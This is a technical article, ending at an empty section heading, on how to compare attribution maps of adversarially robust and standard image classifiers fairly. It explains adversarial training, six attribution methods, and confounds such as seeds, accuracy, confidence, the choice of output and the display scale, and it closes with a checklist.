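# Using feature attributions to compare what robust and standard image classifiers learn

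## Robust training, attribution maps and the question they are used to answer

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. A feature attribution map, or saliency map, assigns each pixel or region of a picture a number that represents how much it mattered to one of those scores. Two classifiers with the same labels and similar accuracy can produce very different maps for the same picture. Since 2018, the contrast between standard and robust models has drawn particular attention. Standard models are trained to minimise average error on unaltered pictures, while robust models are trained to keep their predictions stable under small changes designed to cause errors.

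*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a dog beside two input gradients, the simplest kind of attribution map. An input gradient is the derivative of the classifier's score with respect to each pixel. The map from a network with hardly any robustness looks like noise and bears almost no relation to the photograph, while the dog is visible in the map from a more robust network.

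Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had reported the effect the year before in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). They plotted gradients for networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and a cut-down version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The gradients of standard networks had no coherent pattern, while those of robust networks followed edges and other things a person would notice. They clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest for display, but did no other processing. They called the result an unexpected benefit of robustness, described their experiments as exploratory, and credited Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez with a similar finding on digits and characters.

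Etmann and colleagues made their networks robust with a different method, penalizing the size of the gradient during training, and saw the same effect, so it does not depend on one training method. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, agrees but cautions that claims that robust models see more as people do are based mostly on visual inspection of images. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why the robust maps have so few large values.

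### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is large when the network gives the correct label y of picture x a low probability. Networks trained this way are brittle: a change too slight for a person to notice can turn a confident right answer into a confident wrong one. Adversarial training brings such changes into the training itself. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, the objective is

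min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over pictures and their labels. The formula reads from the inside out. For each picture, find the change δ that raises the loss most, among all changes of size at most ε. Then choose weights that keep even this worst loss low. People speak of an "adversary" who picks δ, though in practice the adversary is an optimisation routine.

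The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so under it the adversary may alter every pixel as long as no value changes by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. If each value shifts by 8 of the 255 brightness levels, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, the change measures about 0.03 in ℓ∞, 1.7 in ℓ2 and 96 in ℓ1. A budget must therefore be stated with its norm. Tsipras and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 4/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.314 under ℓ2.

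Nobody can find the worst δ exactly for a network of realistic size. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here. The procedure starts from a random point inside the budget, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss. If the result falls outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed picture, an operation written Π. Then it repeats:

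xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

For CIFAR-10, the attack altered the picture in seven steps of 2 brightness levels each, with a total ℓ∞ budget of 8. The network then took an ordinary training step on the result.

The evidence that PGD's result can stand in for the true maximum is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly, even though the altered pictures were far apart. A much worse δ could still exist, but methods that use only gradients do not seem to find it.

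Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", a large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on such pictures after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network reached only 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack. A model is "robust" only relative to a norm and a perturbation budget, and even within that budget this one failed more than half the time.

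### Six ways to draw the map

The table below gives the main attribution methods in one notation. S(x) is the network's score for the class in question, xᵢ is one pixel value, and x′ is a baseline image, commonly all black. A ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

| Method | Formula | What it measures |
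|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ | How fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly |
| Input × gradient | xᵢ · ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ | The pixel's contribution to the score, treating the network as linear |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt | The pixel's share of the change in score between the baseline and the picture |
| SmoothGrad | (1/n) Σₖ ∂S(x + gₖ)/∂xᵢ, each gₖ random Gaussian noise | Average sensitivity over noisy copies of the picture |
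| Guided backpropagation | As the input gradient, but each ReLU passes back R · 1[a > 0] · 1[R > 0], where a is its forward input and R the backward signal reaching it | Which pixels feed the score through active units, counting only positive signals |
| Grad-CAM | ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ), where Aᵏ is the k-th activation grid of a late layer and wₖ the average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over that grid | Which regions contain the patterns that raise the score |

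*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the input gradient to deep image classifiers. Its argument starts from a linear classifier, S(x) = w·x + b, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Simonyan et al. dropped the gradient's sign and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. Differences in this processing are one reason two maps of "the gradient" may not look alike.

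Sensitivity and contribution are different quantities. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments whose total value in ten years is 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient ranks the second investment far ahead. But if someone puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, 1,050 of the final capital comes from the first and only 100 from the second. The gradient correctly ranks the investments by sensitivity, but the first contributes more to the total. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the contribution.

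Multiplying the gradient by the input image can distort the attribution map. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that a sharp black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. Black pixels have value zero, so their attribution is always zero, and a map for a black ball on a white background would leave out the ball. Because outlines in these maps may come from the photograph, the maps should be used cautiously when judging whether robust models attend more to outlines.

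Integrated gradients address another weakness, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows with a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though only x could have raised the output. Integrated gradients add up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the picture x, so they include the part where the output rises. The values over all pixels sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

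Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckle in raw gradient maps came from unstable derivatives. They found that the derivative for a single pixel can vary widely between two images that look identical to a person. Their method, SmoothGrad, reduces the speckle by averaging the maps for about 50 copies of an image, each with added noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range. They did not claim to know whether the speckle was an artefact or accurately showed that the network depends on scattered pixels. That uncertainty matters here because speckle is what distinguishes the maps of standard models from those of robust ones.

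Each of the last two methods is strong where the other is weak. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*. It produces crisp, detailed maps, but they acknowledged that it is not the gradient of anything the network computes. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compared it with their own method on a photograph of a cat and a dog. Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for "tiger cat" as for "boxer", while Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for the first label and the dog for the second. But Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, only 14 × 14 cells for the networks they mainly used, so they can show where the animal is but not which of its details mattered.

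### Core features, shortcuts and inductive bias

A feature here is any property of a picture that a classifier could use, such as a silhouette, a fur pattern or a patch of blue. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the classification of birds as landbirds or waterbirds as its running example. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. Suppose that in some training set they always do, and that landbirds always appear in front of land. One classifier could then use the bird itself, such as its bill and feet, while another could use only the background. Both would label every training picture correctly, so training error could not distinguish them, but they would disagree about a picture of a duck on a lawn.

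The bird's own traits are core features because they belong to the object being classified. The water is a shortcut, or spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the object. This distinction depends on the task. In habitat recognition, the water would be the core feature and the duck the shortcut. Moving the duck to the lawn and recording what happens to the prediction is an intervention that tests the classifier's reliance on the background without an attribution map.

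The two classifiers fit the training data about equally well, so which one training produces depends on the training procedure's inductive bias, its preference for some predictors over others that fit the data similarly. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measured this bias with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. The colour of each shape predicted the label 90% of the time. A ResNet-18, a common image network, relied more on whichever shape was larger. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network favoured it even where its colour predicted the label less well. A network's reliance on a feature therefore depends both on how well the feature predicts the label and on how easily the network can extract it, which they call availability.

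Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification task in which adversarial training must select different features from standard training. One feature matches the label 95% of the time, and many others are each only weakly correlated with the label. A standard linear classifier combines the weak features and is more than 99% accurate. An adversary with a small ℓ∞ budget can shift all the weak features in the wrong direction at once, which reduces this classifier's accuracy to less than 1%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the single strong feature instead and is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Whether the two kinds of training also select different features on photographs of dogs is an empirical question, and attribution maps look like a natural way to answer it.

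### From two maps to two objectives

The argument that leads from the dog's two maps to a claim about training goes like this:

1. For the same pictures, the attribution maps of the standard and the robust model differ.
2. So the two models use different features.
3. So the two training objectives prefer different features, which is to say that their inductive biases differ.

It is an attractive argument, and every line of it can fail.

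Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten changes none of its predicted labels, but it makes every gradient of a score ten times as large. The original and rescaled networks use the same features, yet on a shared colour scale one map would look faint and the other saturated. Rescaling each map separately removes that problem, but a handful of extreme pixels can then set the scale for all the rest. Smilkov and colleagues capped values at the 99th percentile to keep some maps from coming out almost entirely black. If one model's gradients have more extreme values than the other's, applying the same display rule to both will make their maps look different in ways that have little to do with features. Numerical measures of sparsity or of overlap with edges have the same problem.

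An attribution map is faithful to the degree that it ranks pixels by their actual effect on the prediction. A map with crisp outlines can still be unfaithful. According to *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), guided backpropagation largely recovers parts of the input image, regardless of the network's prediction. It also failed the tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which input gradients and Grad-CAM passed. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of such tests depend on the data and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version.

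Comparing standard with robust models raises a more specific problem, because the same attribution method may be faithful for one model and not for the other. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) report that large gradients picked out the relevant pixels reasonably well in robust models but could fail badly in standard ones. One cause they identify is feature leakage, in which a map marks places where the deciding feature appears in other images but not in this one. A noisy map and a clean one could therefore come from two models that use the same features, if only the clean map is accurate.

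Classifiers that use different features can also produce similar maps, because a map shows only locations and two features can share a location. The texture of a cat's fur and the shape of its body cover much the same pixels, so a classifier that relies on texture and one that relies on shape might both produce a bright, cat-shaped patch. Similar maps are evidence of similar features only if the features being compared lie in different parts of the picture, as the duck and the water do.

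Even if interventions show that the two models use different features, the training objective may not be the reason. The CIFAR-10 models of Mądry and colleagues differ in accuracy by eight percentage points on unaltered images, and a standard model that was eight points less accurate than another might also use different features. Pretrained models often differ in their training images, data augmentation or length of training too. Two standard models that start from different random weights will also give somewhat different maps, so the difference between standard and robust models needs to be compared with that smaller difference.

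Adversarial training also covers many objectives, one for each choice of norm and budget. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that the alignment of input gradients with perception rises with robustness up to an intermediate level and then falls, so a comparison of two models at one budget is weak evidence about the next budget up. Random noise is another possible explanation, since Smilkov and colleagues got sharper maps by adding noise to the training images, without an adversary. A comparison meant to show that worst-case training causes a preference for some feature should therefore include a third model, trained on random changes of the same size.

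## Setting up a fair comparison: models, outputs and scale

If you download one standard and one robust network and plot their gradients for the same photograph, the maps will differ because of the training objective, but also because of architecture, training data, random seeds, accuracy and the software that turned derivatives into colours. Matching the models removes some of these causes. Researchers can measure the effects of the others, or choose an output and scale that keep them from affecting the map.

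### Matching the models

The two models should differ only in their loss, with the same architecture, training pictures and data augmentation (the random crops, flips and colour changes applied during training). Architecture matters because it affects which changes to a picture a network ignores. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compared ResNets and VGGs, two families of image network, after standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It measured the extent to which changes that leave one network's internal representation intact also leave another's intact. Two ResNets shared many of these invariances when trained with the same loss, and fewer when one was standard and the other robust. Comparing a robust VGG with a standard ResNet would mix the effects of architecture and loss.

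The usual way to match the training is to keep every setting the same. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, recommend tuning the settings under standard training and then reusing them for the robust model. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, also kept the settings fixed. But settings that suit one objective may suit the other badly. When Bhusal and colleagues trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with an ℓ∞ budget of only 1/255. At the same budget, a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer network) trained on the whole of ImageNet lost less than four points. Most of the 25-point loss therefore seems to come from that particular set-up, and some of the change in the maps might too. It is safer to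 train the robust model twice, once with the shared settings and once with its own, and check that the finding holds both times.

The ImageNet figure comes from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), by Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, who published their trained networks. These networks are the natural starting point for anyone without the computing power to train robust ImageNet models. All of them, including the standard ones, were trained for 90 passes over the data with the same optimiser. The table gives the accuracy of the ResNet-50s on unaltered pictures at a selection of budgets.

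| ℓ2 budget | Accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 75.80 | 0 (standard) | 75.80 |
| 0.05 | 75.59 | 0.5/255 | 73.73 |
| 0.25 | 74.14 | 1/255 | 72.05 |
| 1 | 70.43 | 2/255 | 69.10 |
| 3 | 62.83 | 4/255 | 63.86 |
| 5 | 56.13 | 8/255 | 54.53 |

The collection has one network for each combination of architecture and budget, so it can't show how much maps vary between seeds, and it has no control trained on random noise. Both require training new networks, which usually means using smaller pictures or fewer classes. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) used the published networks for ImageNet and trained their own on CIFAR-10 and on 100 ImageNet classes. Their results also show the risk of relying on the small datasets alone. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the internal representations of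 different networks grew more alike as the budget rose, but this trend did not hold consistently on the other two datasets.

The strongest reason to cover a range of budgets comes from the small ones. Lunk and colleagues show maps for ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with several ℓ∞ budgets. As the budget shrinks towards zero, the maps approach a sparse one, but the map at exactly zero is noisy. Comparing only a standard model with one trained at 8/255 would miss the sparsest maps, which lie in between. Margeloiu and colleagues saw a different pattern on photographs of skin lesions, where they judged that the maps followed the lesion best at ℓ2 budgets of 4 and 7 and that noise began to return at 9. They suspect that the best budget varies from picture to picture.

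There is no fixed conversion between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, twice an ℓ2 budget of 3. But changing a single pixel completely stays within that ℓ2 budget and exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. A practical solution is to pair models by accuracy. The ℓ2 model at 3 and the ℓ∞ model at 4/255 differ in accuracy by about one point, so a difference between their maps is unlikely to reflect a difference in accuracy.

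### Seeds as a yardstick

Differences between training objectives should be judged against differences between random seeds. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) shows how large the differences between seeds can be. They trained 200 networks on each of two image datasets and compared the networks' input gradients for the same image. As a reference, they compared one network's gradients for different images.

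On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, changing the seed altered the map as much as changing the picture did, with an average correlation of 0.61 in both cases. By a second measure, the structural similarity index (1 for identical images), changing the seed altered the map more, with a score of 0.25 across networks and 0.50 across pictures. On microscope images of bowel tissue, the maps were far more stable across seeds, with a correlation of 0.92 across networks and 0.00 across pictures. The size of the seed effect evidently depends on the dataset, so researchers can't take it from another study.

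"Seed" should cover every source of randomness in training. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) varied the starting weights, the order of the training images and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Networks with the same architecture gave different SHAP maps, which score each input by its average effect when added to sets of other inputs. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) studies vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. There, three seeds on one data distribution led to three different regimes, labeled aligned, inverted and unexplainable. An investigator who used only one seed per training objective could easily mistake such a chance difference for an effect of the objective.

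The spread between seeds may also differ between standard and robust models. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, found that maps from two networks with different seeds and partly different training pictures agreed more after adversarial training. By contrast, Klabunde and colleagues found that the predicted labels of networks with different architectures agreed less as the budget rose. Each training objective therefore needs several seeds of its own.

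Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, offer a design that carries over well. They trained networks to predict human ratings of how authentic AI-generated images look, with ten versions of each architecture. They measured consistency within an architecture by the average similarity between pairs of attribution maps. To compare architectures, they averaged each one's ten maps into a prototype and correlated the prototypes. Maps were mostly stable within an architecture, but agreement across architectures was generally weak, even between models that predicted about equally well. Averaging removes much of the seed noise, so that noise is less likely to explain the weak agreement. The ten versions shared a frozen network and differed only in a small trained part on top, so fully retrained networks would probably vary more.

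Applied to training objectives, five seeds each give ten pairs of standard models, ten pairs of robust models and 25 mixed pairs. Suppose that maps correlate at 0.3 within the standard group and 0.7 within the robust group. If each map consists of a pattern common to its group plus independent seed noise, the highest correlation to expect between the groups is

√(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46

even when the two patterns are identical. A mixed correlation of 0.45 would then be no evidence of a difference between objectives, although it looks low beside 0.7. A mixed correlation of 0.1 would be. The 25 mixed pairs come from only ten networks, so error bars should come from resampling networks, not pairs.

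Some attribution methods are partly random, so their maps can vary even when the network and image stay the same. Meaningful Perturbation, for example, starts from a random mask and searches for a small mask that lowers the score. *SAM* (2020) found that the method's maps depended less on the random start, and on its other settings, for robust classifiers than for ordinary ones. Running such a method several times on one network separates the variation it introduces from the variation due to training.

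### Lower accuracy and lower confidence

The robust ResNet-50 at an ℓ2 budget of 5 is almost 20 percentage points less accurate than its standard counterpart, and this difference alone might be associated with different features. Robust models are also usually less confident, meaning they give their chosen label a lower probability. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, report an average confidence of 0.89 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.56 for a robust one. Gradients of a probability or a loss shrink as confidence nears 1, so the attribution maps can differ because of confidence alone.

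The most common remedy is to use only pictures that every model labels correctly. Bhusal and colleagues averaged their measurements over 1,000 such pictures, and Nourelahi and colleagues chose 2,000 for each pair of models. This avoids comparing the map of a correct answer with the map of a mistake. The models can still differ in confidence, since the 0.89 and 0.56 above are averages over pictures that both models got right. The filter also favours easy pictures. If a standard model relies on water to recognise ducks, it is likely to mislabel a duck on a lawn, and the filter will then discard that picture. The discarded pictures deserve a separate analysis, with the same label explained for both models.

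The accuracy gap nearly disappears at small budgets. The published robust ResNet-50 loses only 0.2 points of accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 and less than 2 points at 0.25. If its maps already differ from the standard model's by more than the variation between seeds, lost accuracy is a poor explanation. For larger budgets, a useful control is a standard network stopped early in training, when its accuracy equals the robust network's. Salman and colleagues' collection also contains a robust network four times as wide that reaches 75.5% at an ℓ2 budget of 1, nearly the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, but the architectures in that comparison no longer match.

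There are two imperfect ways to match confidence. The first is to divide all of a model's class scores by a constant, called the temperature, chosen to make the two models' average confidence equal. This doesn't change any predicted labels, but the models' confidence on individual pictures may still differ. The second is to keep only pictures on which the two models' confidences are close, say within 0.05. When the averages are as far apart as 0.89 and 0.56, those pictures will be unusual for at least one of the models.

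Another option is to freeze each model's features and train a new linear layer, or head, on them for a different task. Salman and colleagues did this for twelve other datasets. On photographs of pets, their best robust and best standard networks reached 92.1% and 91.9%, leaving almost no accuracy gap. On CIFAR-10, however, the robust network was 14 points ahead, reversing the original gap. This option therefore requires a new task on which the models happen to be about equally accurate.

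New heads also remove some accidental variation. Klabunde and colleagues retrained the heads of their most robust ImageNet networks and found that the networks' predictions agreed more, although accuracy and some robustness declined. However, attribution maps computed through a new head show which of the available features that head uses, and the original classifier may have weighted them differently.

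### Which output to attribute

For each class i, the last layer of a classifier produces an unbounded number called the logit, fᵢ. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p of the correct class. A "gradient map" can be the derivative of the logit, the probability, the log-probability or the loss, and these choices are not interchangeable. In work on robust models, Bhusal and colleagues attribute the logit of the predicted class, and Gong and colleagues attribute its probability. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) uses the log-probability, and *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2018) uses the loss.

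| Output for class c | Its gradient | Changes if every logit gains the same g(x)? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, f_c | ∇f_c | Yes, by ∇g | Includes whatever raises all classes together |
| Difference of two logits, f_c − f_k | ∇f_c − ∇f_k | No | Depends on the rival class k |
| Log-probability, log p_c | ∇f_c − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ | No | Fades as p_c approaches 1 |
| Loss, −log p_c | Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ − ∇f_c | No | Same map as the log-probability, with the sign reversed |

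The third column rests on an argument by Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding any function g(x) of the picture to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged for every picture, because the factor exp(g(x)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels. Predictions and losses therefore stay the same. But the gradient of each logit gains ∇g, which can be anything.

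In an example with two classes and a picture of three pixels, the logit gradients are (2, 0, 0) for class 1 and (−2, 0, 0) for class 2, so both maps put all the weight on the first pixel. Adding a function g with gradient (0, 5, 0) to both logits changes their gradients to (2, 5, 0) and (−2, 5, 0), and the second pixel now gets the most weight for both classes. Yet that pixel has no influence on the choice between them, because the difference of the logits still has gradient (4, 0, 0).

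Adversarial training does not determine which g a network ends up with. Adding g does not change the loss on any permitted version x + δ of a picture, so it does not change the largest of these losses, which is what adversarial training minimises. The original network and the shifted one are therefore equally good solutions under both the standard and the adversarial objective. Which one training reaches depends on other factors, such as the architecture, the starting weights and any penalty on weight size. Two logit maps could therefore differ solely because the networks have different g.

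*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) introduced such a shift into a VGG19 trained on ImageNet by adding the same quantity, computed from the network's late activations, to every logit. This badly distorted heatmaps based on the logits but did not change those based on the probabilities. Because the network was deliberately altered, the result does not show that ordinary training produces shifts of this size.

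Srinivas and Fleuret do give a reason to expect that training affects this part of the logit. Logits can also serve as a rough model of what pictures of each class look like, and the authors suspected that orderly gradients reflect how well this model fits real pictures. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a training term that improved the fit gave clearer logit gradients, and one that worsened it gave noisier ones. An object's clear outline in a robust model's logit map might therefore reflect what the network has learned about pictures in general, and only partly how it tells classes apart.

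The log-probability is immune to the shift but sensitive to confidence. With two classes its gradient is

∇log p₁ = (1 − p₁)(∇f₁ − ∇f₂)

For the example above, a confidence of 0.89 gives (0.44, 0, 0) and a confidence of 0.56 gives (1.76, 0, 0), four times as much for the same difference in logits. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that when a model is very confident about a picture, the true gradient of the loss is so close to zero that noise from training can outweigh it. This could make a standard model's loss map look speckled.

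Dividing the gradient of log p_c by 1 − p_c gives the gradient of the log-odds, log(p_c / (1 − p_c)), which does not depend on g and does not fade in this way. For a plain input gradient, the division scales every pixel's value by the same factor, so the ranking of the pixels stays the same. For SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, it can change the ranking, because these methods add up gradients from many images, each with its own p_c.

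A difference of logits avoids both problems but needs a rival class. The map for "boxer" against "tiger cat" may differ from the map for "boxer" against "bulldog". Both models should therefore use the same pair of classes, because using each model's own runner-up as the rival may produce maps that explain different comparisons. Subtracting the average of all the logits from f_c also cancels g and needs no rival.

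No single output gave the best maps in experiments. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses networks with a planted trigger, a pattern that forces a certain label, so the location that a map should highlight is known. Grad-CAM-type methods did better with probabilities, while integrated gradients and related methods did better with logits. Results for plain gradients fluctuated, though logits generally helped both gradient-based and integration-based methods locate the trigger. The logit difference is a sensible default because it keeps much of what makes logits useful and removes the shift, and the log-probability can serve as a check. A difference between standard and robust models that appears only in the bare logit maps is suspect.

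Whichever output is chosen, the model's behaviour does not fully determine the gradient. Black and colleagues prove that for almost any two-class classifier there is another that assigns the same label to every picture, but whose gradients are those of an unrelated function except close to the boundary between the classes. Since all the labels match, both classifiers also resist the same attacks. Gradients can differ greatly even when the losses are nearly equal. Srinivas and Fleuret add a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss, ε·sin(mx), where ε now means the height of the ripple. If ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, no loss changes by more than 0.001, but the derivative can change by 10. The largest loss within a perturbation budget also changes by at most 0.001, so the ripple would barely affect the quantity that adversarial training minimises.

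### Putting two maps on one scale

Raw gradients of standard and robust models differ greatly in size, so comparing them requires a common scale. Ranking the pixels by importance removes all differences of size, but it also hides how sparse each map is. For example, the maps (90, 4, 3, 2, 1) and (24, 22, 20, 18, 16) have identical rankings, although the top pixel has 90% of the total in the first and 24% in the second. Dividing each map by the sum of its absolute values preserves this difference. Ranks are also less reliable in sparse maps, because nearly all the pixels are close to zero and their order is mostly noise. Ranks are suited to checking whether two maps highlight the same pixels, while shares of the total are suited to measuring how concentrated each map is.

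Neither scale guarantees that equal numbers mean equal importance. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) question whether a score of zero means "uninformative", whether an 8 means twice the importance of a 4, and whether a 5 means the same for one input as for another. They tested the first of these with artificial logic problems that included an input irrelevant to the answer. Many methods gave that input scores that were above zero or varied strongly. Low nonzero scores across the background of a standard model's map may therefore mean nothing. Computing a statistic for each picture and averaging the statistics is also better than averaging raw scores over pictures.

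Signs raise a similar difficulty. A positive input gradient means that brightening the pixel raises the score, but a pixel can be evidence for the class and still have a negative gradient, as in a black nose that helps identify a dog. In input × gradient and integrated gradients, the sign shows whether the pixel's contribution raised or lowered the score. In the backdoor benchmark, plain gradients consistently needed absolute values to perform well, integration-based methods needed them less, and Grad-CAM and its relatives hardly needed them at all. It also matters whether absolute values are taken before or after adding pixels together. If two neighbouring pixels score +3 and −3, adding them first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 6. Speckled maps with alternating signs will therefore look much weaker if the pixels are added first.

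The same goes for combining the three colour channels. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value, whereas Margeloiu and colleagues added the absolute values. The first rule ranks a pixel with channel gradients (4, 0, 0) above one with (2, 2, 2), by 4 to 2, while the second ranks it below, by 4 to 6. Preprocessing can also distort the comparison. ImageNet classifiers usually subtract the average colour and divide by about 0.225. If one network performs this step internally and the other takes already preprocessed images, gradients with respect to their inputs differ by a factor of more than four for reasons unrelated to training.

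Integrated gradients depend on the baseline image, and a baseline of zero is black before normalisation but the average colour, a medium grey, afterwards. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) describes two networks that take the same pictures, except that the second network's pictures have a constant added to the pixels. A correction inside one network makes their predictions and gradients identical. Suppose a pixel has weight 2 and value 0.3, and the constant is 0.5. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give the pixel 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 in the first network and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 in the second. Changing the second network's baseline to 0.5 makes the two attributions equal.

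Two models may score the same baseline image differently, and completeness then makes their attribution maps add up to different totals. Bhusal and colleagues use an all-zero baseline, and Margeloiu and colleagues use random pixel values. Results are more convincing if they hold with both kinds of baseline.

Grad-CAM, by contrast, can hide a real difference because its grid is coarse. For a 224 × 224 image, the last block of a ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 cells, each covering 1,024 pixels. Enlarging this grid to the size of the image gives a smooth blob however the model was trained. Nourelahi and colleagues found that maps of this type looked alike for standard and robust models on most images, while gradient maps did not. The models may use the same region but different details within it, or the gradients may differ for reasons unrelated to features.

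Averaging the gradient map over the same cells helps to settle the question, because any remaining difference is in which regions the maps highlight. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares models at this coarser level by ranking regions on a 16 × 16 grid, and finds that the resulting correlations are stable across seeds for two architectures. However, Grad-CAM is still affected by the logit shift, because its weights are gradients of the chosen score.

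Many comparisons go wrong at the display stage because most software scales each map separately. A nearly flat map with values from 0.010 to 0.012 and a peaked one with values from 0 to 5 will both run from black to white. Margeloiu and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile, as Smilkov and colleagues did, then rescale them to between 0 and 1. In a 224 × 224 map, the cap gives about 500 pixels full brightness. If a sparse map has only 200 pixels that matter, the cap falls to the level of the background and rescaling brightens the background, which can make the sparser of two maps look noisier.

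One safeguard is to show every pair of maps twice, once with each map scaled separately and once with each map's values as shares of its total, on a common colour scale. Choosing pictures at random and not telling judges which model produced which map protects against their preference for tidy outlines.

### A checklist

1. Use the same architecture, data, augmentation and length of training, and check whether tuning the robust model separately changes the result.
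2. Train several seeds for each objective, and compare mixed pairs of models with pairs from within each group.
3. Cover a range of budgets, including very small ones, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and add a model trained on random noise.
4. Report accuracy and confidence. Analyse the pictures that all models label correctly, then look at the rest.
5. Explain the same class, against the same rival, in both models. Attribute a difference of logits and repeat with the log-probability.
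6. Fix the treatment of signs, colour channels, preprocessing and baseline before looking at any maps.
7. Use ranks to compare location and shares of the total to compare concentration. Average gradient maps over Grad-CAM's cells before comparing the two.
8. Show maps on a common colour scale as well as separately scaled, for pictures chosen at random.

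## Measuring how the maps differ

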